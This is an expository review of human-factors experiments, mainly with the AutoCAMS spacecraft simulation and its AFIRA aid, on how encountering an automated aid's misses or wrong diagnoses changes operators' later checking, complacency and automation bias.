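# How experiencing automation failures changes later checking of automated aids

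## What it means to check an automated aid, and how checking is measured

People who have seen an automated aid make a mistake tend to check its later outputs more thoroughly than people who have only seen it work. Warning people that the aid can fail is a poor substitute for this experience. In the main experiments, everyone received the warning, but those who had also experienced a failure checked more.

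An automated aid is a system that detects a problem, diagnoses it or recommends a response, and whose output a person can accept or reject. Examples include car navigation and a control-room system that sounds an alarm and names the faulty component. Such aids are usually but not always right, so the user has to decide each time whether to believe the output, a task that is easy to neglect. Psychologists first studied this neglect among people who supervise automatic processes. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) gives the example of pilots who rely on the autopilot so much that they stop monitoring it properly. Research on aids that give advice followed, and much of what it has found about failures and later checking comes from one group of psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology, working with one simulated spacecraft.

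### Checking, trust and reliance

Checking, or verification, means looking at independent information to test whether an aid's output is right before acting on it. This excludes rereading the aid's message, which is not independent information, and following the advice to see whether it works. An operator who does the latter learns something about the aid, but too late to prevent the first mistake.

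Trust is a person's stated confidence in the aid, and researchers measure it by asking. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked participants to rate their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale from "not at all" to "absolutely". They hid the question in an 18-item questionnaire about the whole simulated system so that participants would not guess the study's purpose and adjust their answers to suit it.

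A person's trust rating is weak evidence of how much they will check an aid. Someone who thinks highly of an aid may still test all of its output because the instructions require it or the stakes are high, while someone with serious doubts may be too busy to test any of it. Trust and checking can also change at different speeds. Reichenbach and colleagues found that trust recovered after a failure while checking stayed high.

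Reliance is acting on the aid's output, whether or not the operator checked it first. Silence counts as output too, so an operator who continues other work because no alarm is sounding is relying on the alarm. Research on simple warning systems often separates responses to warnings from responses to silence and uses narrower terms for them. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey's *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008) adopts Meyer's distinction between "compliance", which is acting on a warning, and "reliance", which is taking no precautions while the warning system signals that all is well. This distinction matters for aids that both sound alarms and diagnose faults, since a person might doubt the diagnoses without questioning whether silence means all is well.

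Choosing not to use the aid is different from checking it, because the operator ignores its diagnosis and works out the fault from scratch. This makes checking hard to measure from records of mouse clicks, since working out a fault and testing the aid's diagnosis involve opening much the same information. An operator who opens a lot of it may be checking the aid carefully or may have given up on it altogether.

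### The AutoCAMS simulation

The simulated spacecraft, AutoCAMS, is based on the Cabin Air Management System, which Hockey and colleagues built to study how stress affects complex work. The participants in the Berlin experiments were engineering students who looked after the life-support system of a space cabin. In AutoCAMS 2.0, the version that Manzey and colleagues describe most fully, five subsystems control oxygen, nitrogen (which sets the cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. As long as nothing breaks, the software keeps all five within their target ranges.

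Nine malfunctions can occur, all in the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem. A valve can block, leak or stick open, a sensor can fail, or the mixer valve can develop a defect. When the system detects a fault, a master alarm turns red and a counter starts showing the seconds since the fault began. At the same time, the aid, called the Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent (AFIRA), displays its diagnosis on the screen.

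AFIRA's other functions vary by experiment. The simplest version gives a diagnosis and leaves the rest to the operator. A second version adds a list of actions for the operator to carry out, and the most automated version performs the actions itself once the operator confirms the diagnosis. With the first two versions, the operator picks a repair order from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, and the operator must keep the affected subsystem steady by hand during that time unless the version of AFIRA in use does so. If the repair matches the fault, the alarm turns green. Otherwise it stays red, and the operator must control the subsystem manually until a correct repair is complete.

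Before sending the repair order, the operator can check AFIRA's diagnosis against the raw data, which consist of tank levels, flow rates through the valves and a history graph for each subsystem. Each malfunction has its own symptoms, such as a nitrogen flow well below its standard level. Often the operator has to compare two readings, because neither is enough alone. Most diagnoses take two to four readings to check. The hardest also require the operator to intervene in the system and watch how it responds, because two different faults produce the same readings until then.

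AutoCAMS hides all of these readings. To see one, the operator clicks on the tank, the flow meter or the graph, and the value appears for 10 seconds. This would be a poor design for a real control room, but it is useful in an experiment because every look takes a little effort and is recorded in a log file. If the gauges had always been visible, the researchers would have had to track people's eyes.

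Two other tasks compete with checking for the operator's time. Every 60 seconds the operator must enter the current carbon dioxide value. At random moments, about twice a minute in AutoCAMS 2.0, an icon representing the communication link with the spacecraft appears, and the operator must click on it as fast as possible. Both tasks continue during a fault, so checking flow rates takes time away from logging carbon dioxide, and an operator who trusts AFIRA without checking saves that time. According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), people become complacent about automation when they have several tasks at once and manual work competes with the automated task for their attention, so the researchers would probably have seen much less complacency without these competing tasks.

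The participants knew how to check, so ignorance is not a convincing explanation for the readings they skipped. In the 2012 experiments, they spent a first session of several hours learning to find and manage faults before they worked with AFIRA. Reichenbach and colleagues added a 45-minute test of manual fault-finding on a second day and admitted only those who passed. The experimenters also told everyone that AFIRA was highly reliable but imperfect, and that they should always test its diagnoses before acting on them. The simulation alone cannot show whether students with a day or two of practice behave like professionals with years of it.

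### Three measures of checking

The most important measure is the verification score. To calculate it, researchers first work out which readings are needed to test the diagnosis of each fault completely. They then use the log file to find the share of those readings that the operator opened between the alarm and the repair order. A score of 0 means that the operator accepted the diagnosis without opening any of them, and a score of 1 means that the operator opened all of them.

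In an invented example, AFIRA reports a leaking oxygen valve, and fully testing that diagnosis requires five readings. The operator opens three of them before sending the repair order, which gives a score of 3/5, or 0.6. Reopening one of the three would not raise the score, and neither would checking the temperature graph, which is irrelevant to the valve.

A score of 0.6 does not mean a 60 percent chance of catching a mistake. Suppose that AFIRA is wrong and only one of the five readings contradicts it. If that reading is one of the two the operator skipped, the three they checked could not reveal the error. If it is one of the three they checked, that reading alone was enough to spot the error, and they did not need to check any others.

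The score also depends on what researchers put in the denominator. Bahner and colleagues count all the readings relevant to testing a diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues compute two scores, one out of all the useful readings and a stricter one out of only the readings that a complete test requires. For the hardest faults, the strict score also includes interventions. If an operator learns to skip readings that are useful but not required, the first score falls while the strict score stays the same, so a drop in the first score alone may reflect efficiency rather than carelessness. Two papers can therefore report different scores for people who were equally careful, and comparisons are safest between groups within one experiment.

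The second measure is the time from alarm to decision, whether or not the decision is right. It starts when the master alarm appears and ends at the first repair order or, with the version of AFIRA that carries out the repair itself, when the operator confirms or rejects the diagnosis. This measure is coarser than the verification score. Forty seconds might include four careful looks, or one look and a long interruption from the carbon dioxide log, and people also get faster with practice without checking any less. Manzey and colleagues also calculate the time per reading, which helps to distinguish an operator who studies a value from one who clicks on it and moves on.

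Both of these measures begin with an alarm, so they can't be used when the aid misses a fault and no alarm sounds. For that situation, Bahner and colleagues count the readings an operator opens per minute while AFIRA reports nothing wrong. They use the last 120 seconds before each fault, so an operator who opens 30 readings in that time has a rate of 15 a minute. The rate has no maximum, and there is no list of required readings to compare it with. Researchers can therefore use it to tell whether one group watched the system more closely than another, but not whether either group watched closely enough.

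All three measures share a limitation, because an operator can click to open a reading without taking in what it displays. To test for this, Reichenbach and colleagues had AFIRA give a wrong diagnosis at the end of each session and stopped the program as soon as the participant had accepted or rejected it. They then asked what AFIRA had proposed, which readings the participant had opened, and how the critical values related to one another. A participant who had opened the right readings but could not answer the last question had carried out the steps of a check but taken in little of what the readings showed.

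### Complacency, automation bias and two kinds of error

Complacency means checking an aid less than the situation calls for. Suppose AFIRA reports a blocked nitrogen valve, and testing this takes three readings. The operator opens only one and sends the repair order. AFIRA was right, so the alarm turns green a minute later. The operator was still complacent, because complacency depends on how much the operator checked, not on the outcome. With a reliable aid, complacency will rarely lead to a bad outcome.

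Whether someone is complacent then depends on how much checking the situation calls for. The Berlin experiments use a complete test as the standard and count anything less as some degree of complacency. This standard is demanding, and one could object that a busy person may be right to test a very reliable aid only occasionally.

Automation bias is the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for information. Mosier and Skitka, who introduced the idea in the 1990s, called this use of an aid a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". In AutoCAMS, for example, an operator who sees the oxygen level drop during manual practice might open the tank level, the flow rate and the history graph to find out why. Later, when AFIRA displays a cause, the same operator might read it and not investigate further.

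That operator is also complacent. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* treats complacency and automation bias as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention at the centre of both. However, an operator may open every necessary reading, notice that one of them contradicts AFIRA, and side with AFIRA anyway. This operator is not complacent, because the check was complete, but Manzey and colleagues still count following the aid in this case as a form of automation bias.

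An operator makes a commission error by following a wrong recommendation. For example, AFIRA reports a leaking valve when the valve is blocked, and the operator sends the repair order for a leak. Experimenters can score the error from the logged order without judging the operator's state of mind.

An omission error is a failure to notice a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, an oxygen valve begins to leak, AFIRA does not report it, and the operator keeps entering carbon dioxide values while the oxygen level drifts. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, operators had to click on an icon to show that they knew a fault was present. They committed an omission error only if they had not clicked by the time some value passed the outer boundary of its target range.

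A commission error follows from a wrong diagnosis, in which the aid reports a fault but names the wrong cause. An omission error follows from a miss, in which the aid reports nothing although a fault is present. Opening readings after an alarm protects against a wrong diagnosis but not against a miss, because a miss triggers no alarm. Looking for faults during quiet periods protects against misses but not against wrong diagnoses.

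### When a failure becomes an experience

Failure experience means having encountered an error by the aid and recognised it as an error. Being told by an instructor that errors can occur does not count, and the experiments depend on separating the two. Bahner and colleagues told all participants that AFIRA might fail and warned them to cross-check it. During training, half of them then encountered misses, while the other half worked with an aid that made no mistakes. Because both groups received the warning, it cannot explain a difference between them.

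The requirement that the person recognise the error matters because an unnoticed failure looks to the operator like a success. Suppose a valve starts to leak while the operator is busy with the secondary tasks, and both AFIRA and the operator miss it. The experimenter records one failure of the aid, but the operator remembers a quiet few minutes in which no alarm sounded and none seemed necessary. If this experience changes later behaviour at all, it should reduce checking. The people who watch the system least have the most need to learn from a miss, but they are also the most likely to overlook it.

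A wrong diagnosis is easier to recognise. If an operator accepts one and sends the wrong repair order, AutoCAMS keeps the alarm red and the operator still has to control the subsystem by hand. The operator must then work out what went wrong. AFIRA's diagnosis is an obvious possible cause, but picking the wrong line in the maintenance menu could also leave the alarm red.

Misses come with no such signal, so experimenters have to supply one. In the training that Bahner and colleagues designed, AFIRA missed two of ten faults. Participants had to write down every fault, and after each of three 20-minute units the experimenter reviewed their records and told them how well they had detected faults. Participants who had not noticed a miss would learn of it then. Without this feedback, the group meant to experience failures would have included people who believed they had experienced none, and any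 effect of the training would have appeared weaker than it was.

The feedback makes the result harder to interpret, however. The paper describes the fault records and feedback sessions when describing the group that experienced the misses. If the other group had neither, then the groups differed in more than their experience of AFIRA failing. The first group had also spent an hour listing faults, knowing that somebody would mark the list, and that alone might teach people to watch the gauges.

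## Checking during a run of correct outputs and at the first failure

An operator who skips a check on a reliable aid usually suffers no bad consequences and saves time for other tasks. Manzey and colleagues start from this fact and describe two feedback loops through which experience changes checking, one that reduces it and one that restores it.

### The two feedback loops

In the first loop, each correct output adds to the operator's trust, and as trust grows the operator puts less effort into checking. If nothing bad follows, the saved effort acts as a reward, so the operator checks even less. Manzey and colleagues call this process self-amplifying and liken it to "learned carelessness", a concept they take from Luedtke and Moebus (2005). On this view, even operators who start out careful can become careless if checking less has no bad consequences.

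The second loop begins when the aid makes an error. The operator then trusts the aid less and goes back to checking it. Manzey and colleagues expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a correct output, partly because Lee and Moray had found in 1992 that a single failure can considerably reduce people's trust in a system.

With a good aid, however, the second loop rarely starts. Suppose an aid is right 90 percent of the time and its errors are independent of one another. An operator who accepts 20 diagnoses in a row without checking has a 12 percent chance that all of them are right (0.9 to the power of 20). If the aid is right 99 percent of the time, the chance is 82 percent. The more reliable the aid, the longer an operator can usually skip checks without accepting a wrong diagnosis, and the less the operator is likely to be checking when an error comes.

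An operator who checks less during a run of correct outputs may just be learning, since 18 correct diagnoses in a row are good evidence that an aid is reliable. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for someone with no other information, estimates the chance of an error as (errors so far + 1) / (outputs so far + 2). After 18 correct outputs, this estimate falls from 1 in 2 to 1 in 20, and a person who revises their estimate this much has a good reason to check less.

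According to the learned carelessness explanation, skipping a check is rewarding in itself, so checking should keep falling even after the operator's estimate of the aid's reliability has levelled off. A drop in checking during a run of correct outputs could therefore reflect either learned carelessness or a rising estimate of reliability. To favour learned carelessness, researchers would have to show that people kept reducing their checks while their estimate of the aid's reliability did not rise.

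### Steady and varying reliability

In an early and influential pair of experiments, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, 1993) found that people overlook more of an automated system's failures when its reliability stays constant than when it varies. They tested 40 people on a flight simulation run on a personal computer. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), a report for the US Navy, gives the full design of what appears to be the first experiment, with 24 adults.

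Each participant did three tasks at once. Two were manual: keeping a moving target in the centre of a window with a joystick, and pumping fuel between tanks to keep the two main tanks at the right level. The third was to supervise an automated system that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in every 10 minutes, the pointer on one of the gauges shifted away from the middle, which counted as a malfunction. Normally the automation detected this, turned on a red warning light and corrected the fault within 4 seconds. The automation failed only by missing malfunctions. When it did, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

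For some participants the automation detected 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every 10-minute block (87.5 percent), for others it detected 9 (56.25 percent), and for the rest it alternated between the two levels from block to block. The experimenters told all participants that the automation was not completely reliable and that they had to catch whatever it missed. Everyone completed twelve blocks, and the automation worked in the first ten.

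In the first block, the constant-reliability and varying-reliability groups did not differ significantly in how many of the malfunctions missed by the automation they caught. In each of the next eleven blocks, the varying group caught significantly more. After the fourth block it was catching more than 80 percent, while the constant group's rate stayed low. The two groups did equally well at tracking and fuel management, so the varying group did not catch more malfunctions by neglecting its other work.

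The number of failures does not explain why the varying group watched more closely. Over the ten blocks, the automation missed 70 malfunctions for each participant with constant low reliability, 45 for each with varying reliability, and 20 for each with constant high reliability. Yet the constant low group did worse than the varying group. It also did not differ significantly from the constant high group, although with 24 participants split four ways, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

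Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the advantage of varying reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of "premature cognitive commitment", a fixed view that people form when they first encounter a device and that hardens with each similar encounter. On this explanation, people become complacent because the automation's reliability stays the same, even if it is mediocre. In the first feedback loop of Manzey and colleagues, people become complacent because the automation is right, so automation that misses almost half of all malfunctions should not earn much trust.

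The two explanations may be more closely related than they seem, because participants do not experience a failure they don't notice. If a participant overlooked a malfunction, the pointer returned to the middle after 10 seconds and the work went on. A participant in the low-reliability group who noticed only two of the seven misses in a block would have seen the automation succeed nine times and fail twice, an apparent reliability of 82 percent instead of 56. Participants who neglected checking because they had a good opinion of the automation would then have missed failures that might have lowered that opinion. This is conjecture, since detection rates alone cannot show what the participants believed about the automation.

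Detection is also an indirect measure of checking. A participant who missed a malfunction may not have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without noticing the problem. The instructions probably made participants look at the gauges less, because the experimenters told them to focus on tracking and fuel management now that automation had taken over the gauges. Both groups received these instructions, so they cannot explain the difference between the groups, but they make the low detection rate in the constant group less surprising.

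Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring the gauges was their only task, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So constant reliability makes people inattentive only when they also have other tasks. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports complacency in both experts and novices, and concludes that simple practice does not overcome it.

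### Checking over 18 correct diagnoses

In the flight simulation, the automation failed at least twice every 10 minutes. Manzey and colleagues' first experiment is closer to the situation in the two-loop account, in which an aid is repeatedly correct. Its log files also record checking directly.

The 56 participants formed four groups of 14. One group managed faults in AutoCAMS without an aid throughout, and the other three each worked with a different one of AFIRA's three versions. The session had five 40-minute blocks, with six matched faults in each. Everyone worked by hand in the first block. The aided groups had AFIRA in blocks two to four, but not in the fifth.

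AFIRA correctly diagnosed all 18 matched faults in its three blocks, after making no errors in the practice trials. The fourth block ended with a seventh fault, which AFIRA misdiagnosed.

During the run of correct diagnoses, participants opened fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful for testing a diagnosis, to a similar degree with all three versions of AFIRA. However, they still opened an average of 93.5 percent of the strictly necessary readings, and this share did not change significantly from block to block. Manzey and colleagues regard dropping the extra readings as a sensible way to save effort.

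This result fits poorly with the idea of learned carelessness. Eighteen correct outputs in a row should be enough to start the first loop, which should reduce necessary checks as well as superfluous ones. The run may have been too short. Manzey and colleagues point out that such effects usually develop over months or years, while a laboratory study has only a few hours to produce them. Some of the decline may also have happened during the practice trials before the second block. Checking would then have already fallen to 93.5 percent, but nobody measured the level it fell from.

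Participants did skip some steps, and they skipped more when a check took more work. For the simplest faults, which needed two readings, they completed 97.6 percent of the necessary steps. This fell to 93.1 percent for faults that needed three or four readings and to 91.1 percent for the hardest ones, which also required interventions. AFIRA had been right about all three kinds of fault, so differences in trust probably don't explain the decline. Participants seem to have skipped steps because they were tedious.

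Most of this shortfall came from the group whose version of AFIRA carried out the repairs itself. When checking the hardest faults, these participants usually opened the readings but skipped the interventions. Manzey and colleagues note that they never had to operate the controls after sending a repair order, and suggest that they carried this habit into their checking. The group also accepted diagnoses faster, taking an average of 20.9 seconds to send a correct repair order, compared with more than 28 seconds in each of the other aided groups, even though all three received the same help with diagnosis. So the amount of work an aid takes over after a decision can affect how carefully people check before making it.

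### Two meanings of "first-failure effect"

When a reliable aid first fails, people often handle the failure badly. Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, attribute this to the long period in which the automation worked properly beforehand. Manzey and colleagues included a wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block to simulate this pattern, which they call a "first automation failure effect".

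The phrase could equally describe how the first failure affects the way people treat later outputs. Someone whose aid has never failed before may lose more trust or add more checks after the first failure than after a second or third.

Either effect can occur without the other. An operator who accepts a wrong diagnosis and never discovers the mistake has handled the failure badly but has no reason to change how they check. Another might spot the error at once and then check everything for the rest of the day.

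The two effects also require different experiments. Researchers can test whether a reliable run makes people handle a failure badly by comparing people who have had such a run with people who have had a shorter one or no aid at all. To test whether the first failure changes behaviour unusually strongly, they need to measure checking before and after both the first failure and a second one.

### The first wrong diagnosis

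Of the 42 participants who had AFIRA, 18 (43 percent) followed its wrong diagnosis at the end of the fourth block. In the unaided group, 13 of 14 participants (92.9 percent) identified the same fault correctly, so students with this training could usually diagnose it without the aid.

Six of the 14 participants who received only a diagnosis followed AFIRA, as did 7 of the 14 who also received a list of actions and 5 of the 14 whose AFIRA carried out the repair. These differences were not significant, but the groups were so small that the result is weak evidence about whether one version is safer than another.

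By the time the seventh fault arrived, the unaided group had diagnosed 24 faults by hand that day, and the aided groups only six. This difference in practice could explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. The aided groups had diagnosed between 81 and 86 percent of faults correctly by hand in the first block, and their accuracy did not change significantly when they lost AFIRA in the fifth. At that rate, about a sixth of them would probably get a typical fault wrong on their own, far fewer than 43 percent.

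Eleven of the 18 had opened every necessary reading before they followed AFIRA. An incomplete check therefore accounts for the wrong repairs of only the other seven, or one in six of the aided participants.

AFIRA also improved performance on the faults it diagnosed correctly. Participants who used it diagnosed about 100 percent of the 18 matched faults correctly, compared with 91 percent in the unaided group. If the seventh fault is included, the average aided participant got between 18 and 19 of 19 faults right, and the average unaided participant got about 17. Aided participants therefore did better overall, despite doing much worse on the one fault AFIRA misdiagnosed. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much damage a wrong repair can do.

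Wrong advice can also mislead professionals. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots dealt with ice on the aircraft. Pilots made better decisions with an aid when its information was accurate, but worse decisions than pilots without one when it was inaccurate. They followed the inaccurate information even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it. The harm was greater when the aid recommended a response as well as identifying where the ice was. *Automated decision aids* (Loft, 2023) reports a similar pattern in a task based on air traffic control, in which participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft. Participants with an aid were more accurate than those without one when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

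These comparisons show that people do worse with wrong advice than with none, but not that a long run of correct advice is the cause. Just as many people might have followed AFIRA's wrong diagnosis if it had come in the second block. Manzey and colleagues varied the length of the run in their second experiment, and participants were no more likely to follow a first wrong diagnosis after 20 correct ones than after five. Only 9 of 44 participants followed it in that experiment, about half the 43 percent rate in the first, so the first rate is not a reliable guide to how often people will follow wrong advice elsewhere.

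### Wrong advice and missing advice

An aid can also fail by giving no advice. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared this with wrong advice at the first failure. According to Wickens and colleagues, earlier comparisons were flawed because participants did not expect both kinds of error equally. People are better prepared for an error they expect, which could make the other kind look more harmful than it is.

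To avoid this, they made both kinds of error a surprise. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulation of environmental process control. A control group never had an aid. For the others, the aid worked perfectly for several trials, which was meant to make them depend on it. Then, without warning, it gave one group wrong advice and another group no advice.

While the aid was correct, participants diagnosed faults faster, more accurately and with a lower workload. Wrong advice and the loss of advice both made all three worse, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more. Participants whose advice had disappeared took longer to reach a diagnosis.

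The likely reason is that missing advice is easy to notice. People who are used to seeing a diagnosis on the screen know, when none appears, that they have to work out the fault themselves. This takes time, but their own diagnosis has a fair chance of being right. A wrong diagnosis looks like the messages on every earlier trial, so nothing prompts them to diagnose the fault themselves.

Wickens and colleagues link the effect of wrong advice to automation bias and the effect of missing advice to complacency. The second link is weaker, because people take longer when they lose help they were using, even if they were not complacent. A slow diagnosis suggests complacency only if it is slower than that of someone who never had an aid.

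The missing advice in the experiment by Wickens and colleagues also differs from the misses in the flight simulation, where the green light stayed on and participants had to discover for themselves that anything was wrong. Participants in the Wickens experiment still produced a diagnosis, so they presumably knew there was a fault. The experiment therefore does not show that wrong diagnoses are more dangerous than silent misses, in which a person may not respond at all.

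Wickens and colleagues recommend that aids indicate when they are less confident. This warning would give people who receive a doubtful diagnosis some of the prompting to check that people who receive no diagnosis already have. It would not help when the aid is confident but wrong.

### A single failure, early or late

If a run of correct outputs makes people less watchful, they should be more likely to miss a late failure than an early one. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) tested this in *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, using an automated system that failed only once. One group did three flight tasks at once: tracking, fuel management and engine monitoring. A second group only monitored the engines, and a third did a simple visual task that required sustained attention.

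When participants had all three flight tasks to do, they were worse at noticing the automation's single failure than at noticing engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines under manual control. Molloy and Parasuraman report that more of these participants noticed the failure if it came in the first 10 minutes of a 30-minute session than in the last 10.

This may not support the first feedback loop. The people with the simple visual task showed the same decline, but those who only monitored the engines noticed the failure equally well early and late. If 20 or more minutes of faultless automation were enough to make people careless, the engine-only group should have declined too. Fatigue or boredom explains the decline on the simple task at least as well, and the combined tasks may have tired people in a different way.

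The finding also seems to conflict with the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in which a longer run of correct diagnoses did not make people more likely to follow a wrong one. The results may differ because an alarm announced the fault in AutoCAMS, so participants could start checking then even if their attention had drifted, whereas Molloy and Parasuraman's participants had to be watching already to notice the failure. Watching for silent failures could therefore get worse over time more than checking a diagnosis that appears on the screen does, although no experiment described so far has compared the two directly.

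### From the first failure to later behaviour

All of these experiments bear on how people handle a failure when it happens, but they offer much less evidence on whether a first failure changes later behaviour unusually strongly. The first experiment by Manzey and colleagues offers none, because AFIRA's wrong diagnosis was its last output. Participants worked by hand in the next block, so they had no diagnoses to check.

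For the last two 10-minute blocks, Parasuraman and colleagues created a complete failure by switching off the automation that watched the gauges, so participants had to detect all 16 malfunctions in each block themselves. The constant-reliability group improved but did not reach the level of the varying-reliability group. This suggests that people can become more watchful when automation breaks down completely, but that recovering from complacency takes more than a few minutes.

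However, the automation had already missed at least 20 malfunctions for each participant in the group before this failure. The participants also had 16 malfunctions to detect per block, up from two or seven, and people generally detect frequent signals more easily than rare ones. Their improvement may therefore be due as much to having more malfunctions to detect as to anything they learned about the automation.

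In the second experiment by Manzey and colleagues, participants' trust ratings dropped sharply after the aid's first wrong diagnosis and dropped again, by less, after the second. This fits the idea that a first failure has a special impact on what people think of an aid. But trust and checking do not always change together, so the result leaves open whether people also add more checks after a first failure than after a second.

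## Which checks increase after which kind of failure

An aid like AFIRA sounds an alarm when something breaks and names the cause. An operator who has seen it do one of these jobs badly might start to doubt everything it does, or only that job. If the doubt extends to both jobs, a trainer could use one kind of failure to make people check the whole aid. If it doesn't, people who have seen the aid miss a fault will keep accepting its diagnoses, and people who have seen it give a wrong diagnosis will keep assuming that nothing is wrong when there is no alarm.

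### Responses to alarms and responses to silence

Earlier research on simple warning systems raised a similar question. A smoke detector can go off when there is no fire (a false alarm) or stay silent when there is one (a miss). In Meyer's terms, people comply with the detector when they leave the building because it sounds, and they rely on it when they skip checking the kitchen because it is silent. A false alarm gives people reason to doubt the next alarm, so it should reduce compliance, while a miss gives them reason to doubt the silence, so it should reduce reliance in this narrow sense.

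Bahner and colleagues mention several studies in which false alarms and misses affected compliance and reliance differently, but researchers still disagreed about whether the two are independent. The two might not be independent, because an operator who looks at the gauges during quiet periods already knows something about the system's state when the next alarm sounds, and may judge that alarm differently as a result. People may also form a single opinion of a device, for instance that it is badly made, and apply it to both alarms and silence.

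Findings about smoke detectors also don't transfer directly to an aid that makes diagnoses. When AFIRA names the wrong cause, its alarm is still correct because something has broken. The operator should then act on the alarm but doubt the diagnosis, which isn't possible with a smoke detector. Operators also need to check for AFIRA's two failures at different times, looking for misses during quiet periods and for wrong diagnoses after an alarm.

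In 2006, Manzey, Bahner and Hueper reported an AutoCAMS experiment that gave the first sign that people adjust these checks separately. Participants who had seen wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not open more readings while AFIRA was silent. The finding about silent periods came from an exploratory analysis, and Bahner and colleagues concede that it has no clear-cut interpretation. They therefore ran another experiment with misses in training instead of wrong diagnoses.

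### Training with misses

Bahner and colleagues predicted that, compared with a warning alone, training with misses would make people watch the system more closely in quiet periods and commit fewer omission errors. They expected no change in how thoroughly people checked diagnoses or how often they followed a wrong one.

The researchers recruited 24 engineering students and excluded one who did not follow the instructions for detecting faults. In training, AFIRA missed two of ten faults for half of the students, while the other half were only warned that it could fail. Everyone then worked with AutoCAMS for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. AFIRA detected and correctly diagnosed the first nine. It missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a wrong diagnosis for the fourteenth.

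In the quiet periods before the first nine faults, the group that had experienced misses opened an average of 19.06 readings a minute, about a third more than the 14.43 in the group that had only been warned. The gap did not change significantly over the nine faults. Its true size is uncertain, because the test statistic that Bahner and colleagues report implies a 95 percent confidence interval from almost zero to about nine readings a minute.

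The warned group was also checking the system, opening 14 readings a minute, or about one every four seconds. But the count includes every reading a person opened, whether or not it could have revealed a fault.

The difference was much larger when AFIRA first missed a fault in the test. In the warned group, 80 percent made an omission error, compared with 18.2 percent in the group that had experienced misses.

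These percentages correspond to 8 of 10 people and 2 of 11, so the comparison omits two of the 23 participants, and the paper does not explain why. The omission probably doesn't matter much, because even if both had behaved in the way least favourable to the hypothesis, the groups would still have differed by nearly 50 percentage points.

Training with misses had no detectable effect on how much participants checked diagnoses. Both groups opened about 60 percent of the relevant readings before sending a repair order, and this did not change over the nine faults. When AFIRA gave its wrong diagnosis at the end, 74 percent of participants followed it. The proportion was almost the same in both groups, although the people trained with misses had by then experienced four misses, two in training and two in the test.

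The experiment had so few participants that only a large difference in diagnosis checking would have been statistically significant, so misses may have had a small effect that it could not detect. Bahner and colleagues also did not directly test whether misses affected watching during quiet periods more than diagnosis checking. Finding that one effect was significant and the other was not is weaker evidence of a difference between them than a direct comparison would be.

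The 2006 experiment makes up for some of this weakness. The verification score, which stayed level in 2008, rose in 2006 after training with wrong diagnoses. The number of readings in quiet periods stayed level in 2006 but rose in 2008. Neither measure is therefore too crude to detect an effect of training, and in each experiment the one that rose matched the kind of failure people had experienced.

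Bahner and colleagues go further and conclude that omission and commission errors are independent. Participants who committed one kind of error were not more likely to commit the other, and those who watched closely in quiet periods were not especially thorough with diagnoses. But with 23 people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.4 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

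The claim of independence is also in tension with *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping. The two views are compatible if independence means only that training can change one kind of checking without the other. Both kinds require attention, but at different moments, and a failure may teach operators to be more attentive at only one of them.

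### Why the difference vanished at the second miss

When AFIRA missed another fault later in the test, the two groups did about equally well. Omission errors stayed at 18.2 percent in the group that had trained with misses and fell from 80 to 22.2 percent (2 of 9 people) in the warned group.

Bahner and colleagues take this as further evidence that failures change behaviour directly. The warned group had now experienced a miss itself, and this single miss during the test seems to have affected its behaviour as much as two misses in training had affected that of the other participants.

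The warned group caught up in the middle of the test, without any training session or review between the two misses. People can evidently learn to catch misses without the written records and feedback used in training, although these may have strengthened its effect. The participants who met misses in training had to write down every fault, and the experimenter then reviewed their records. This exercise could have taught them to look for faults even if AFIRA had never missed one. It could also explain why they did not check diagnoses more, since it was about finding faults and not about explaining them.

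The thirteenth fault may also have been easier to notice than the tenth. The trained group did no better on the thirteenth, which counts slightly against this explanation, but only two people in that group had missed the tenth, so there was little room for improvement.

It is also unclear how long the change in the warned group lasted. If the faults were evenly spaced, the second miss came about 20 minutes after the first, so a brief period of alertness would have been enough to catch it. It is also uncertain whether these participants caught the second miss because they opened more readings, since Bahner and colleagues report reading rates only for the periods before the first nine faults. Before the first miss, those who caught it had not been watching significantly more closely than those who overlooked it.

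Because the difference disappeared, people can learn about misses on the job, but the first miss can do harm before they notice it. Eight of ten people in the warned group let a cabin value drift out of range before they signalled the fault. A drift like this is harmless in a simulation, so it makes sense for trainers to let people experience their first miss there.

### Training on one failure and meeting the other

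Bahner and colleagues trained people with misses, and the 2006 experiment trained them with wrong diagnoses. In a later experiment, researchers compared both kinds of training. They trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process that an automatic system helped to repair. For some participants, the system detected and correctly diagnosed every fault. For others, it detected faults but diagnosed them wrongly, and for the rest, it failed to detect them. After a week, which allowed time for the lessons to fade, all of them worked with the simulation for three hours and encountered both a wrong diagnosis and a miss.

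Automation bias was very high when people who had trained with misses encountered a wrong diagnosis, as one would expect if people learn only about the function that failed. They had learned in training that the system sometimes failed to report a fault, but nothing had taught them to doubt the diagnoses it gave.

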